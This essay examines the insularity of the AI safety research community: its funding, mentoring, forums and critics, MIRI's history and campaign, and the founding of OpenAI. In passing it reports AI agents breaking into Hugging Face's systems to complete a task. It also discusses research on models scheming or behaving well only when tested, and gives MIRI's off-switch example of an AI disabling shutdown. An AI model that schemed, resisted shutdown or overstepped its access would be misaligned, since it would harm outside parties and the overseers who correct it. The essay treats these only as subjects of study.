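According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, US federal agencies have little interest in funding alignment research, so most non-profits in the field turn to donors who already worry about advanced AI and very often have ties to effective altruism. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024. A researcher who knows what such a donor funded last year will probably propose something similar, even if the donor never asks for it. Defenders rightly reply that funders in every field have preferences, but an alignment researcher has fewer alternatives after a rejection than a biologist, who can usually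 apply to several other agencies with different preferences.

Training passes research topics from mentors to new researchers. In the MATS programme, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, mentors supervise work on topics they know. A fellow who writes a first paper on a mentor's topic becomes qualified to work on it and later to mentor others in it. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. This strong competition probably adds to the effect, because applicants have good reason to present themselves as interested in whatever the mentors do.

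Employers then hire from this pool. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. That is sensible for a small team, but people who already know each other have often read the same books and accepted the same arguments. Many such hires can leave a field with few people who doubt its assumptions.

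Friendship makes it riskier to doubt other people's research. In the San Francisco Bay Area, many safety researchers live with, date or share offices with people who work for AI companies and funders, and METR, a non-profit that tests the companies' models, has hired from both. Someone who decides that a friend's line of research is worthless may lose both the friend and a reference. Transformer found that people generally handle these conflicts in good faith, and academics also have close personal relationships with each other. It is hard to know how much criticism friendship suppresses, because unspoken criticism leaves no record.

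The last of these decisions is where to publish. Many researchers post their work first on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where they can get a detailed response within days. To join the Alignment Forum, researchers must win "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong, and a professional job in alignment isn't enough. The people who judge a newcomer's work have therefore already accepted much of the forum's way of thinking. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor now at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding the usual machine learning conferences. They said they were too busy, didn't know how to write conference papers, and already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Researchers who don't want to talk to outsiders won't learn what outsiders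 would have said about their work, even if they later have more time.

The main defence of the forums is that they are fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in machine learning also works poorly, with overworked reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT, and most of the field reads new work as preprints long before a conference accepts it. So the forums did not replace a well-functioning system. But the argument from speed is strongest for people who expect powerful AI very soon, and an outside reviewer might have questioned that expectation.

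Some direct evidence suggests that outside checking is rare. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of alignment papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie also classified all the papers himself, and he is proposing a code of research norms to fix the problem. Nine of the ten papers discussed their own limitations in substance, which suggests that the community can admit doubt. Independent replication is also uncommon in mainstream AI research, so its absence here may have little to do with the movement.

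Companies also put pressure on researchers. A former OpenAI employee described a review process in which policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for unflattering implications. Researchers avoided starting projects they expected to have trouble clearing. According to another account from inside the company, claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers. This pressure resembles Selznick's co-optation more closely than anything in the non-profit world does. OpenAI would presumably have protected its image with or without a safety movement, but the movement encouraged its researchers to work at such companies.

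### From a fifth of the field to three fifths

Slight preferences can change a field greatly if they persist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of a field's 100 researchers follow one approach. The odds that a researcher follows it are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Each year, funding and mentoring multiply those odds by 1.2. This would happen, for instance, if everyone reapplied for a grant each year and funders renewed the grants of 60% of the researchers who follow the approach and 50% of the rest. After ten years the odds are 0.25 × 1.2¹⁰, or about 1.55, and the approach's share of the field is 1.55 ÷ 2.55, or about 61%.

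| Year | Odds | Share of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.62 | 38% |
| 10 | 1.55 | 61% |
| 15 | 3.85 | 79% |

Nobody in this example acts in bad faith, and a grantmaker could easily fail to notice the preference. Researchers following other approaches may not notice its effect either. If the field grows from 100 researchers to 1,000 over the ten years, their number rises from 80 to about 390, even as their share falls by half.

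A rising share doesn't prove capture, since the same curve would appear if researchers moved to the approach because it worked better. The response to bad results is more informative. Suppose experiments in year five show that the approach is disappointing. If funders and mentors then reverse their preference, so that the odds shrink each year by the factor they used to grow by, the share will be back at 20% in year ten. If the odds keep growing at the old rate, people are choosing the approach for some reason other than its results.

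### What outsiders found when they studied the community

Ahmed and colleagues, a team of five at Princeton, studied how beliefs and recruits move through the AI safety community. In an interview on the Overthink podcast (*Episode 101*), Ahmed said they started in 2022 with the Future Fund, a charity financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and the job listings and career advice of 80,000 Hours. They treated AI safety as sociologists of science might treat a laboratory, and asked how its members decide what counts as knowledge. They traced this through the four activities that hold the community together, from web forums to prize competitions. According to Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, the same team also studied what people who work on alignment do in their jobs.

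Their main finding is that the four activities reinforce one another. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the community's debates into a job at a technology company, and spends her evenings reading forum posts about making language models safer. Work she later posts might become reading for the next student. Ahmed found that recruits came from a small range of subjects, mostly computer science, mathematics, statistics and physics, with some philosophy, and shared a short list of books. In the interview she said it was very hard to point to specific successes or measurable signs that the field had made systems safer. She also noted that 80,000 Hours had promoted AI safety partly because so few people worked on it, a reason that weakened as the money arrived.

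Most of the people she interviewed struck her as earnest, and many did not share the whole philosophy. She remembers people wearing effective altruism merchandise who told her they weren't effective altruists and just liked the community. This supports the argument about friendship more than any theory of a coordinated plot, because people who stay for the community have a reason to avoid arguments that would lose them their place in it.

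The study has limits as evidence of capture. It describes one community without comparing it to another, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than other young fields. It explains how ideas spread, but not which topics researchers would have chosen with different funders. The team started during a brief surge in FTX funding, which ended when the exchange went bankrupt. Ahmed has also worked at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, and she regards many of the community's fears as speculative.

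*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* allows a partial comparison of insularity in the two fields. It maps co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety researchers did 73.5% of their collaborating within their own field, and ethics researchers did 68.2%. The ethics community is nearly as insular, even though it largely lacks the forums and donors that critics blame for insularity in safety. The divide looks less complete in what researchers write about, since half of the authors with at least two papers had covered a mixture of safety and ethics themes. However, the study left out preprints and forum posts, where the safety community is probably most inward-looking.

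In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety that had appeared by November 2023 and found an even wider range of topics. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, which are ordinary engineering problems. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, including the old MIRI topic of whether a system will accept correction. This shows that the movement has not taken over safety research in the broad sense. But their search picked up papers that used words such as "safe" or "robust", and many engineers who write such papers have no connection to the movement. Two recent disputes bear more directly on whether the movement has narrowed its own research.

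### The surge in mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how a neural network arrives at its answers by examining its internal workings. It appeals to people who fear that a model might behave well only because it can tell that someone is testing it. If researchers could read the model's reasons directly, they could tell when this was happening. Some of the interest in the field therefore comes from the problem itself, whatever funders and employers did to encourage it.

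Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the interest went far beyond what the results justified. He called the surge "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". University researchers in language processing complained instead that newcomers ignored mainstream conferences and reinvented existing methods. Two of them, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, wrote in a 2024 paper that their own colleagues joined in anyway. The reasons they gave included students' need for advisors and funders' need for grant recipients.

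Insiders were less united than Hendrycks's account suggests. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 on behalf of FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit. Mechanistic interpretability was among the research directions that excited them most, but Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt wanted more effort put into black-box evaluations, which test what a model does without looking inside it. Cotra thought these could supply up to 85% of what was needed, while interpretability had "no traction" and people backed it in the hope of a breakthrough. She worked at Open Philanthropy at the time, so at least one person at the field's largest funder doubted the approach whose popularity Hendrycks blames partly on funders.

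In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features for people to examine. The tool did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and the team gave it lower priority. Late that year, the company was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work, according to the publication Transformer.

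DeepMind's researchers tried a popular approach, published results that counted against it, and cut back. This is how self-correction should work, although it took years and the team belonged to a rich company that could move its staff to other projects. A small non-profit that had trained everyone in one method and promised its donor results would find this much harder. Hendrycks blamed Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them, so DeepMind's decision also leaves part of his charge unanswered. Testing that part would require comparing what those people funded before and after the bad results. On present evidence, the surge looks more like an ordinary scientific fashion than capture, since university researchers with other sources of money joined it too.

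### Scheming and the apes that learned to sign

Researchers call an AI system scheming if it secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, criticised research on scheming and compared it with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Psychologists had taught chimpanzees to make signs and believed the animals were forming sentences. They were too quick to see human abilities in the animals, and they relied on striking anecdotes without a clear theory of what would count as language.

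Summerfield and colleagues saw similar habits in work on scheming. A small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers, belonged to one close community and expected superhuman AI soon, so they were liable to over-interpret anything that looked like rebellion. Better experiments would guard against this. If a researcher tells a model to reach its goal no matter what and it then deceives someone, the result means little until she knows how often it deceives people without that instruction. Summerfield and colleagues wanted stricter methods because they took the danger seriously.

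This is a stronger case for the critics than interpretability is. Belief in the danger brought people into the field and brought them together, and it could also have biased how they read an ambiguous transcript. This bias doesn't depend on donors, so a scientist with a guaranteed salary could have it just as badly.

The underlying worry became more credible in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. The incident wasn't staged for a paper on scheming, and it harmed an outside company, so it is now harder to argue that researchers find unruly behaviour only because they look for it. But the break-in doesn't vindicate every earlier claim about scheming, because a system can break rules to complete a task without concealing a long-term goal. *Lessons from a Chimp* criticised the evidence for those claims, which may have been weak even if the claims turn out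 to be right.

Herbert Terrace, who did much to end the enthusiasm for ape language research, had led one of the projects himself. He had hoped to show that his chimpanzee, Nim, could make sentences, but after studying the recordings he concluded that Nim was mostly copying his teachers' signs, and he published this in 1979. *Lessons from a Chimp* likewise came largely from people who work on AI safety. Encouragingly, AI safety can evidently produce its own critics, but their criticism only counts as self-correction if later experiments use the controls they asked for.

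### Critics outside and inside

Some critics think the problem goes beyond any one research topic. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, holds that people who demand a halt because AI is so powerful are adding to the industry's hype. *Studying People to Study AI* reports that scholars including Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticise the field's ties to effective altruism and the rationalists for producing uniform views and shutting other people out. They also regard the project of building AGI as a descendant of eugenics. The point about uniform views matters more for the research agenda than the one about eugenics, because an experiment can be sound whatever the origins of the idea behind it.

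Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) give a fuller version in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that examines the social effects of automated systems. They attack longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. They argue that if someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, the result outweighs any present harm. The 1% is also only an expert's opinion, whereas anyone can check the odds of a coin toss by repeating it. They suspect that this reasoning favours dangers that are easy to model. Human rights abuses could weaken democracies until they could not cooperate against any large threat, and Loi and colleagues think this path to collapse is about as plausible as misaligned AI. They say longtermists give it far less attention, but concede that establishing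 such a bias would take empirical research.

It is fair to criticize the arithmetic about future generations, but much of the worry about AI doesn't depend on it. If the field's estimate of a more than 10% chance of catastrophe is right, people alive today have enough reason to act. That estimate could be wrong, and the criticism about presenting opinions as measurements fully applies to it.

Loi and colleagues also argue that extinction is a convenient risk for AI companies, because their profits are safe unless AI escapes control, and in that case nobody will be left to care about profits. Companies can therefore fund safety research and look responsible without changing their business. This explains why a company might like to talk about extinction, but it fits poorly with how companies respond to proposed rules. They fought SB 1047, for example, so they evidently expected even a mild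 law on extreme risk to burden them. The argument applies better to research that companies control than to regulation imposed on them.

The insiders McLean interviewed volunteered many of the same criticisms. Nine of the 17 thought the movement had relied too much on abstract argument, eight called it too insular, and four said its members deferred too much to a few leading thinkers. Five thought it was probably bad that concern about AI risk had helped create OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Three said the community was too close to these companies, whose employees may want their own firm to win and may have signed contracts that limit what they can say. These numbers are minimums, because McLean did not ask everyone about every criticism. He chose interviewees partly for their range of opinions. Nobody from MIRI was available to answer the many criticisms of its research.

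Their remarks on deference come close to what Michels expected. Ole Jorgensen thought that many people defer to others without realising it. Daniel Filan saw newcomers looking for the officially approved way to get involved, which he thought was a mistake. Holly Elmore suspected that the rationalists had deliberately kept to themselves because they wanted to work only with like-minded people. She also thought safety researchers were biased towards technical solutions because they enjoyed technical work. If she is right, the members' own tastes narrowed the agenda before any large donor arrived.

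Evan Hubinger argued that early theoretical work was the best option available, because there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Once such models existed, he thought the best work was all empirical. The timing alone can't show whether the field chose its methods to suit the problem or to suit its employers, since the companies had the models.

Most movements would struggle to produce such a frank list, and Michels's party officials would hardly have volunteered one, but naming a fault in an interview is easy. Nearly two years after the last of these interviews, Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving, still described a small, closed community whose ideas did not get enough scrutiny. In the meantime the field had widened its subject matter, and *Studying People to Study AI* credits critics with pushing it towards technical work on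 governance and towards system safety, which covers the organisations around a machine as well as the machine itself.

The community was partly forced into its insularity. According to Krueger, most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Saphra compares their wariness to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Researchers who couldn't get university posts or public grants had to build their own institutions or give up. This is a convincing defense of the insularity in the 2000s and most of the 2010s. It is much weaker now because, according to Saphra, safety is a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, with no shortage of students. Researchers who set up their own forums because nobody else would listen now have less reason to stay on them.

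### What happened to molecular nanotechnology

Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who had moved to Open Philanthropy, looked for precedents in how people had built up young fields. His *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) covers fields such as bioethics, geriatrics and cryonics, the practice of freezing bodies in the hope of later revival. He found that obvious methods such as fellowships, conferences and professorships often work. Molecular nanotechnology was one of the less successful cases, and it is relevant here because it resembles AI safety.

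In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced a wide public to the idea of tiny machines that would build objects atom by atom. He warned that machines able to copy themselves might get out of control and consume the living world. That same year he co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare society for the technology. An enthusiastic community formed years before there was much laboratory work to discuss, and Drexler did not publish a detailed technical case, *Nanosystems*, until 1992.

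At the end of the decade, the US government set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which brought large sums to the field, but very little went to Drexler's programme. Most of the money went to chemists and materials scientists, who used "nanotechnology" to mean a much wider range of work on very small structures and were embarrassed by talk of runaway machines. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that Drexler's machines could not work, and in a published exchange in 2003 he accused Drexler of frightening children. Muehlhauser thought the early advocates had put much more effort into reaching the public than into making technical progress and winning scientific allies, which may have helped turn established scientists against them.

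AI safety also began with a visionary founder, a popular following and a story of catastrophe that specialists found embarrassing. But its researchers can now run experiments on real systems, which Drexler's followers never could, and prominent scientists such as Hinton have joined them. So established researchers are unlikely to shut the founders out in the same way.

Outsiders captured nanotechnology's agenda. They took the movement's name and prospective funding but dropped its founding question. This complicates the usual advice that AI safety should open itself to the mainstream. A closed community may keep false beliefs because nobody challenges them, but opening it up may let a company or university department attach the word "safety" to work it would have done anyway, such as making a product more reliable. It is still hard to say which problem was worse in Drexler's case, because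 nobody has built his machines or proved them impossible.

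## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: from online community to public campaign

Unlike Drexler's followers, who never got to change their plan, MIRI has changed its plan several times and usually explained why. According to its January 2024 strategy update (MIRI, 2024), Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute. They were in a hurry to build AI because they assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. When Yudkowsky looked into this, he concluded that he had been completely wrong. The institute then began to study how people could build a "Friendly AI", meaning one whose goals fit with what humans want. MIRI dates this change to around 2003, two years earlier than Campos and Schiff do.

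### Finding an audience

Few people had heard of this problem, so from about 2006 to 2012 the institute mostly looked for people who might care about it. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. LessWrong opened in 2009, and the next year Yudkowsky began *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction whose hero applies the scientific method to magic. Much of this material taught clear thinking and hardly mentioned AI. The institute hoped that people who reasoned better would see the danger for themselves.

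Transformer reports that many of today's most prominent safety researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including the Harry Potter story, with helping to bring them into the field. That is probably the institute's largest effect, though it is hard to measure. People explaining their careers tend to remember a vivid book better than a timely job offer, and nobody collects the stories of readers who enjoyed the book but went into other fields. Other people were also raising the question of AI risk. In 2003, for example, Bostrom published his thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Some of these researchers would probably have entered the field without the institute, but later.

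There is better evidence about Karnofsky, who later built Open Philanthropy's AI programme. In June 2010 he wrote on the blog of GiveWell (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. He did not think the institute was a good place for donations, but GiveWell's readers kept asking him to evaluate it, and he planned to attend that year's Summit to learn more. He was writing at the time, and as a critic he had no reason to exaggerate the institute's importance. He might still have found the subject another way, since it was already attracting people like Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), Tallinn told him that the Summit was valuable because it spread these ideas.

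### Karnofsky's critique

In May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) explained on LessWrong why GiveWell still would not recommend the institute. He began with its central goal, and put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% if the institute built an AI it believed to be Friendly, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. His reasons were that the theory would be untested when everything came to depend on it, and that by the institute's own reasoning a small error would be enough to cause disaster.

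Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI. Google Maps scores routes and displays the best one, but it does not drive the car. An advanced AI could similarly work out which action would best serve some purpose and show its answer to a person. Karnofsky called this kind of AI a tool, and one that carries out the action itself an agent. He could find almost no public argument for the institute's assumption that advanced AI would be an agent. He also thought the institute's scenario relied on a sudden jump in ability that the institute had not argued for. He gave more than 90% odds that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

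Karnofsky's criticisms of the organisation were harsher. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from it, about 22% of that year's budget. Its staff seemed to spend most of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training. When he asked them to list everything they were doing (Karnofsky, 2011), the first item was a proposed panel of experts to make sense of research on topics such as diet. He suspected that they thought themselves unusually rational without having much to show for it. He argued that people who believe this about themselves will blame rejection on their critics' poor reasoning and hire those who already agree with them. He concluded that withholding money would probably do more for the institute's mission than giving it.

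The institute responded more openly than most charities do to a bad review. Muehlhauser, who was running it by then, had read a draft of Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken but never clearly answered in writing. In the comments under the post, he described the institute's reforms. It had consolidated its bank accounts, for instance, and three or four people now checked them regularly. When he took over and phoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice before. Yudkowsky wrote that he had not had the ability to run the organisation and had known it.

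Yudkowsky conceded much less on the theory. He accepted that a tool might be somewhat safer, but thought that getting its mathematics right would not be much easier. A systems administrator in the same thread raised a more practical objection from work, where they would write a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, give it the power to act with as little human input as possible. AI companies have since done much the same with language models, and agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Karnofsky was wrong about what companies would choose to build. His doubts about the theory of Friendly goals have held up better, because companies now train their models on text and feedback instead of having programmers write out a goal for the model to maximise.

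### What the mathematics was for

The institute took its present name at the start of 2013. By then it had handed the Summits to another organisation and spun off its rationality training, which partly addressed Karnofsky's complaint about scattered activities. It now concentrated on mathematics. In October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that he needed to describe a set of open problems as quickly as possible, perhaps posting a first draft on Facebook. Colleagues were organising workshops for people with the technical skill to work on these problems. Christiano, who later worked at OpenAI, was developing a result from one of the workshops.

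MIRI called this research Agent Foundations. MIRI thought that people would need a theory of how an ideal agent reasons, decides and changes itself before they could promise anything about a superhuman one, just as engineers need mechanics before they can promise that a bridge will stand.

The off switch shows why such a theory was hard to develop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI scores 10 points for finishing its task and 0 if someone switches it off, which has a 20% chance of happening. Its expected score is 8 points if it leaves the switch alone and 10 if it disables the switch, so it disables the switch. The designers might award 12 points for being switched off, but then the AI will try to get itself switched off. If they award exactly 10, it has no reason to interfere either way, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to fit one to any other AI it builds.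 MIRI's researchers wanted a design that would accept correction and also preserve people's ability to correct it, and the simple scoring rules they tried did not achieve this.

They also studied an AI that designs its own successor. Ideally, the AI could prove that whatever its successor proves is true. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a consistent system of mathematics cannot prove this about itself. An AI that relied on proof alone could therefore fully trust only a successor that reasoned in a weaker system, and each generation would be weaker than the one before. Christiano's workshop result eased a related difficulty by letting a system assign probabilities to statements about its own beliefs with arbitrarily small error.

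These problems are real, but AI companies had little use for the answers because they were building neural networks, which don't prove anything about themselves. In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a programme that involved much more engineering. It hoped to find new foundations for AI that would let people build capable systems and understand how they worked, instead of training networks that even their makers can't read. MIRI kept most of this work private, partly because it feared speeding up the development of dangerous systems.

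In December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. They deserve credit for publishing this, but their loss of hope was the only test outsiders could see. Outsiders could not tell whether the idea was bad, the team had carried it out badly, or the two men had given up too soon. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that the institute did too little to get useful feedback on its work, and secrecy had made this worse.

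### From research to "shut it down"

MIRI spent the next two years looking for another plan. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. In March 2023 he published an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large new training runs. The public response surprised him, and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive, attended a US Senate forum on AI. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

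In the January 2024 update, Bourgon ranked policy and communications above research. MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments were not ready for that, it wanted them to prepare the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. He thought this plan was very unlikely to work, but more likely to than any other he knew of. In May, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gave the objective as "Shut it Down". A member of the new communications team, commenting on a post by Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, said MIRI was still doing some alignment research but much less than before.

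Lisa Thiergart of MIRI dissented in a footnote to the update. She thought MIRI was best at research in the medium and long term. Over the next one to three years, she expected more from making technical arguments to government scientists and AI company leaders than from hoping for substantial regulation.

Some readers were also unhappy. One estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions, so their failure was little evidence of how hard the problem was. Physicists once spent decades searching for the ether, a substance supposed to carry light, because they shared the same assumptions about space and time. Another reader worried that even illusory progress on alignment in the next few years might lead people to stop listening to MIRI about anything else. A defender of the plan replied that MIRI should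 say what it believes and accept the consequences, but he admitted that he would be much less keen on government intervention if he expected researchers to solve alignment in time. MIRI's political campaign therefore depends on a technical forecast that most voters and politicians have no way to check.

### The book and the march

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die, and they say they are not exaggerating. HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race* calls the book a best-seller and describes placards bearing its title at a protest of about a hundred people outside OpenAI's headquarters in November 2026. People can buy a book out of curiosity, so even strong sales would not show how many readers it convinced.

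The book's website also invites people to march in Washington for a treaty banning superintelligence, but only if 100,000 people pledge to come. On the page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, MIRI explains that a large march can be powerful, while a small one can send the wrong message. The condition protects people who sign from joining a poorly attended march and MIRI from organizing one that fails.

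Raemon, who designed the page, made the case for it in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March* (2026). He thinks 100,000 marchers would show politicians that they are not alone if they speak out, which is close to PauseAI's argument about fund managers. But he wants one big event and no permanent campaign. He argues that people are tired of outrage and may agree more readily to a single request. Like Leicht, he also expects a long series of protests to drift into general hostility to technology. One commenter answered that a march of 10,000 would attract attention and make the next one bigger, citing the 2011 election protests in Moscow, which grew from one rally to the next. Raemon pointed out that the first Moscow rally had already drawn at least 50,000.

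The count was 711 when he posted, early in 2026. By 31 May it had reached 1,056, about 1% of the target, and another 1,896 people had asked for updates. The count has probably risen since, because the Hugging Face break-in came later and in September the writer Scott Alexander urged readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to sign. MIRI had not promoted the march hard, and Raemon said it might do so later.

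Still, 1,056 is a poor result for a free pledge attached to a best-seller. The wording may be part of the reason. One commenter supported the demand but gave less than even odds to the claim in the book's title. Another had pledged without believing the claim and suspected that it was putting others off. Raemon agreed that a march of this size would need a broader message. It would probably also need local organisers to persuade people and get them to Washington, and they aren't recruited through a web page. MIRI's site directs people to PauseAI for that kind of work, but in February 2026 a commenter saw no sign that the two groups were planning the march together.

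### What happened in Congress

The strongest claim for the book comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who shares MIRI's alarm. He says it converted Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and presents this as proof that Yudkowsky's methods work. In his account, the book prepared Casar and others to react when the Hugging Face break-in happened. If he is right, this supports the argument for preparing before a crisis.

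Casar talks like someone who has read it. In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), he described an AI that could defy commands to turn it off and compared the contest with China to a race in which whoever crosses the finish line falls off a cliff. But by September 2026 many people were talking this way, and he didn't bring up the book when the interviewer asked why superintelligence was such a danger. It is hard to say how much of his conversion to credit to MIRI without knowing when he read the book and what he did about AI before the break-in.

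That month he and Senator Bernie Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, it would pause advanced AI development and forbid anyone to create or deploy superintelligence. If the book did persuade Casar, this bill is the closest MIRI's public campaign has come to steering AI. But it is only a bill, and MIRI holds that a ban in one country is not useful by itself. Casar replies that American rules would show other governments that the United States is serious about an agreement.

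Soares has also described his reception in Washington. Mowshowitz quotes him from the magazine *Intelligencer* as saying that a meeting planned with one representative grew until about six members had come through the room, asking how much time they had and what they should do. They seemed to him to be asking such questions for the first time. Soares is describing his own importance, but his account is specific and plausible. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* links the sudden interest to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, whose warning spread widely online. The two accounts are compatible, since the resignation may have frightened the members, who then went to Soares because he was in town and had answers ready. MIRI would deserve credit for having someone there, but the meeting has not yet changed a law or a company's plans.

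### Who set the agenda?

MIRI contributed much more in ideas and recruits than in money. Some critics say its warnings helped create the leading AI companies, which would be a far larger effect than anything it has done in Congress. Its mathematical research seems to have had little effect on how companies build AI.

Its main drawback was probably distrust among scientists. Krueger wrote that some established researchers saw unsupported claims on LessWrong and concluded that its users were at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little but feel very sure. That distrust helped keep academics away, and MIRI's absolute tone may also be putting off some potential marchers.

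The evidence mostly suggests that MIRI was not captured. Its leaders cut back its mathematical research against the advice of a colleague and some of their most engaged readers. An organisation that exists to protect itself would have kept that work going, because its community admired the work and its reputation was built on it. According to an automatic summary of MIRI's end-of-2024 update, the institute had reserves to cover two years of spending, so no donor could have dictated the change overnight. The leaders also announced their failure three years before they found a new strategy, which counts against the cynical view that public campaigning was a way to give a failed research institute a new reason to exist.

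Yudkowsky and Soares have changed their plans much more than their beliefs. They have long held that aligning a superintelligence is extraordinarily hard, and they became more convinced of it when their own research programmes disappointed them. As the reader who brought up the ether suggested, those failures could also have meant that they were thinking about the problem in the wrong way. Karnofsky had warned in 2012 about the institute listening mainly to people who shared its preconceptions. If the community did capture MIRI's leaders, it did so by shaping how they interpreted bad results.

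## OpenAI and Anthropic: two companies founded out of concern about AI risk

Altman has claimed that MIRI's warnings helped create AI companies. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing Yudkowsky, who thinks OpenAI may kill everyone, so "more than anyone else" may be exaggerated. But the claim about DeepMind holds up. According to Campos and Schiff, Yudkowsky introduced two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's main donor, and Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and fear of what Google might do with it led to the founding of OpenAI.

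### From a conference about risk to a rival for Google

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer. Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014, and Altman praised it on his blog early the next year. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute invited leading AI researchers from universities and companies, along with experts in economics, law and ethics, to a weekend conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers wanted to find research that would increase the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. They kept the press out so that people could speak freely.

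Anthony Aguirre, who helps run the institute, later described the mood there as positive and collegial. In *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*, he recalled that giant companies were not yet competing with one another. Yudkowsky remembers the period less fondly. In a remark on the quotation site Quotewise, he says OpenAI came out of a conference about AI disaster, presumably this one, and calls it "basically the worst possible way of doing anything".

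*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages made public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI's replies to it. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost definitely no, and that it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. A month later he proposed five people to govern the technology, including Musk, himself and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Dario Amodei and Christiano both attended OpenAI's founding dinner.

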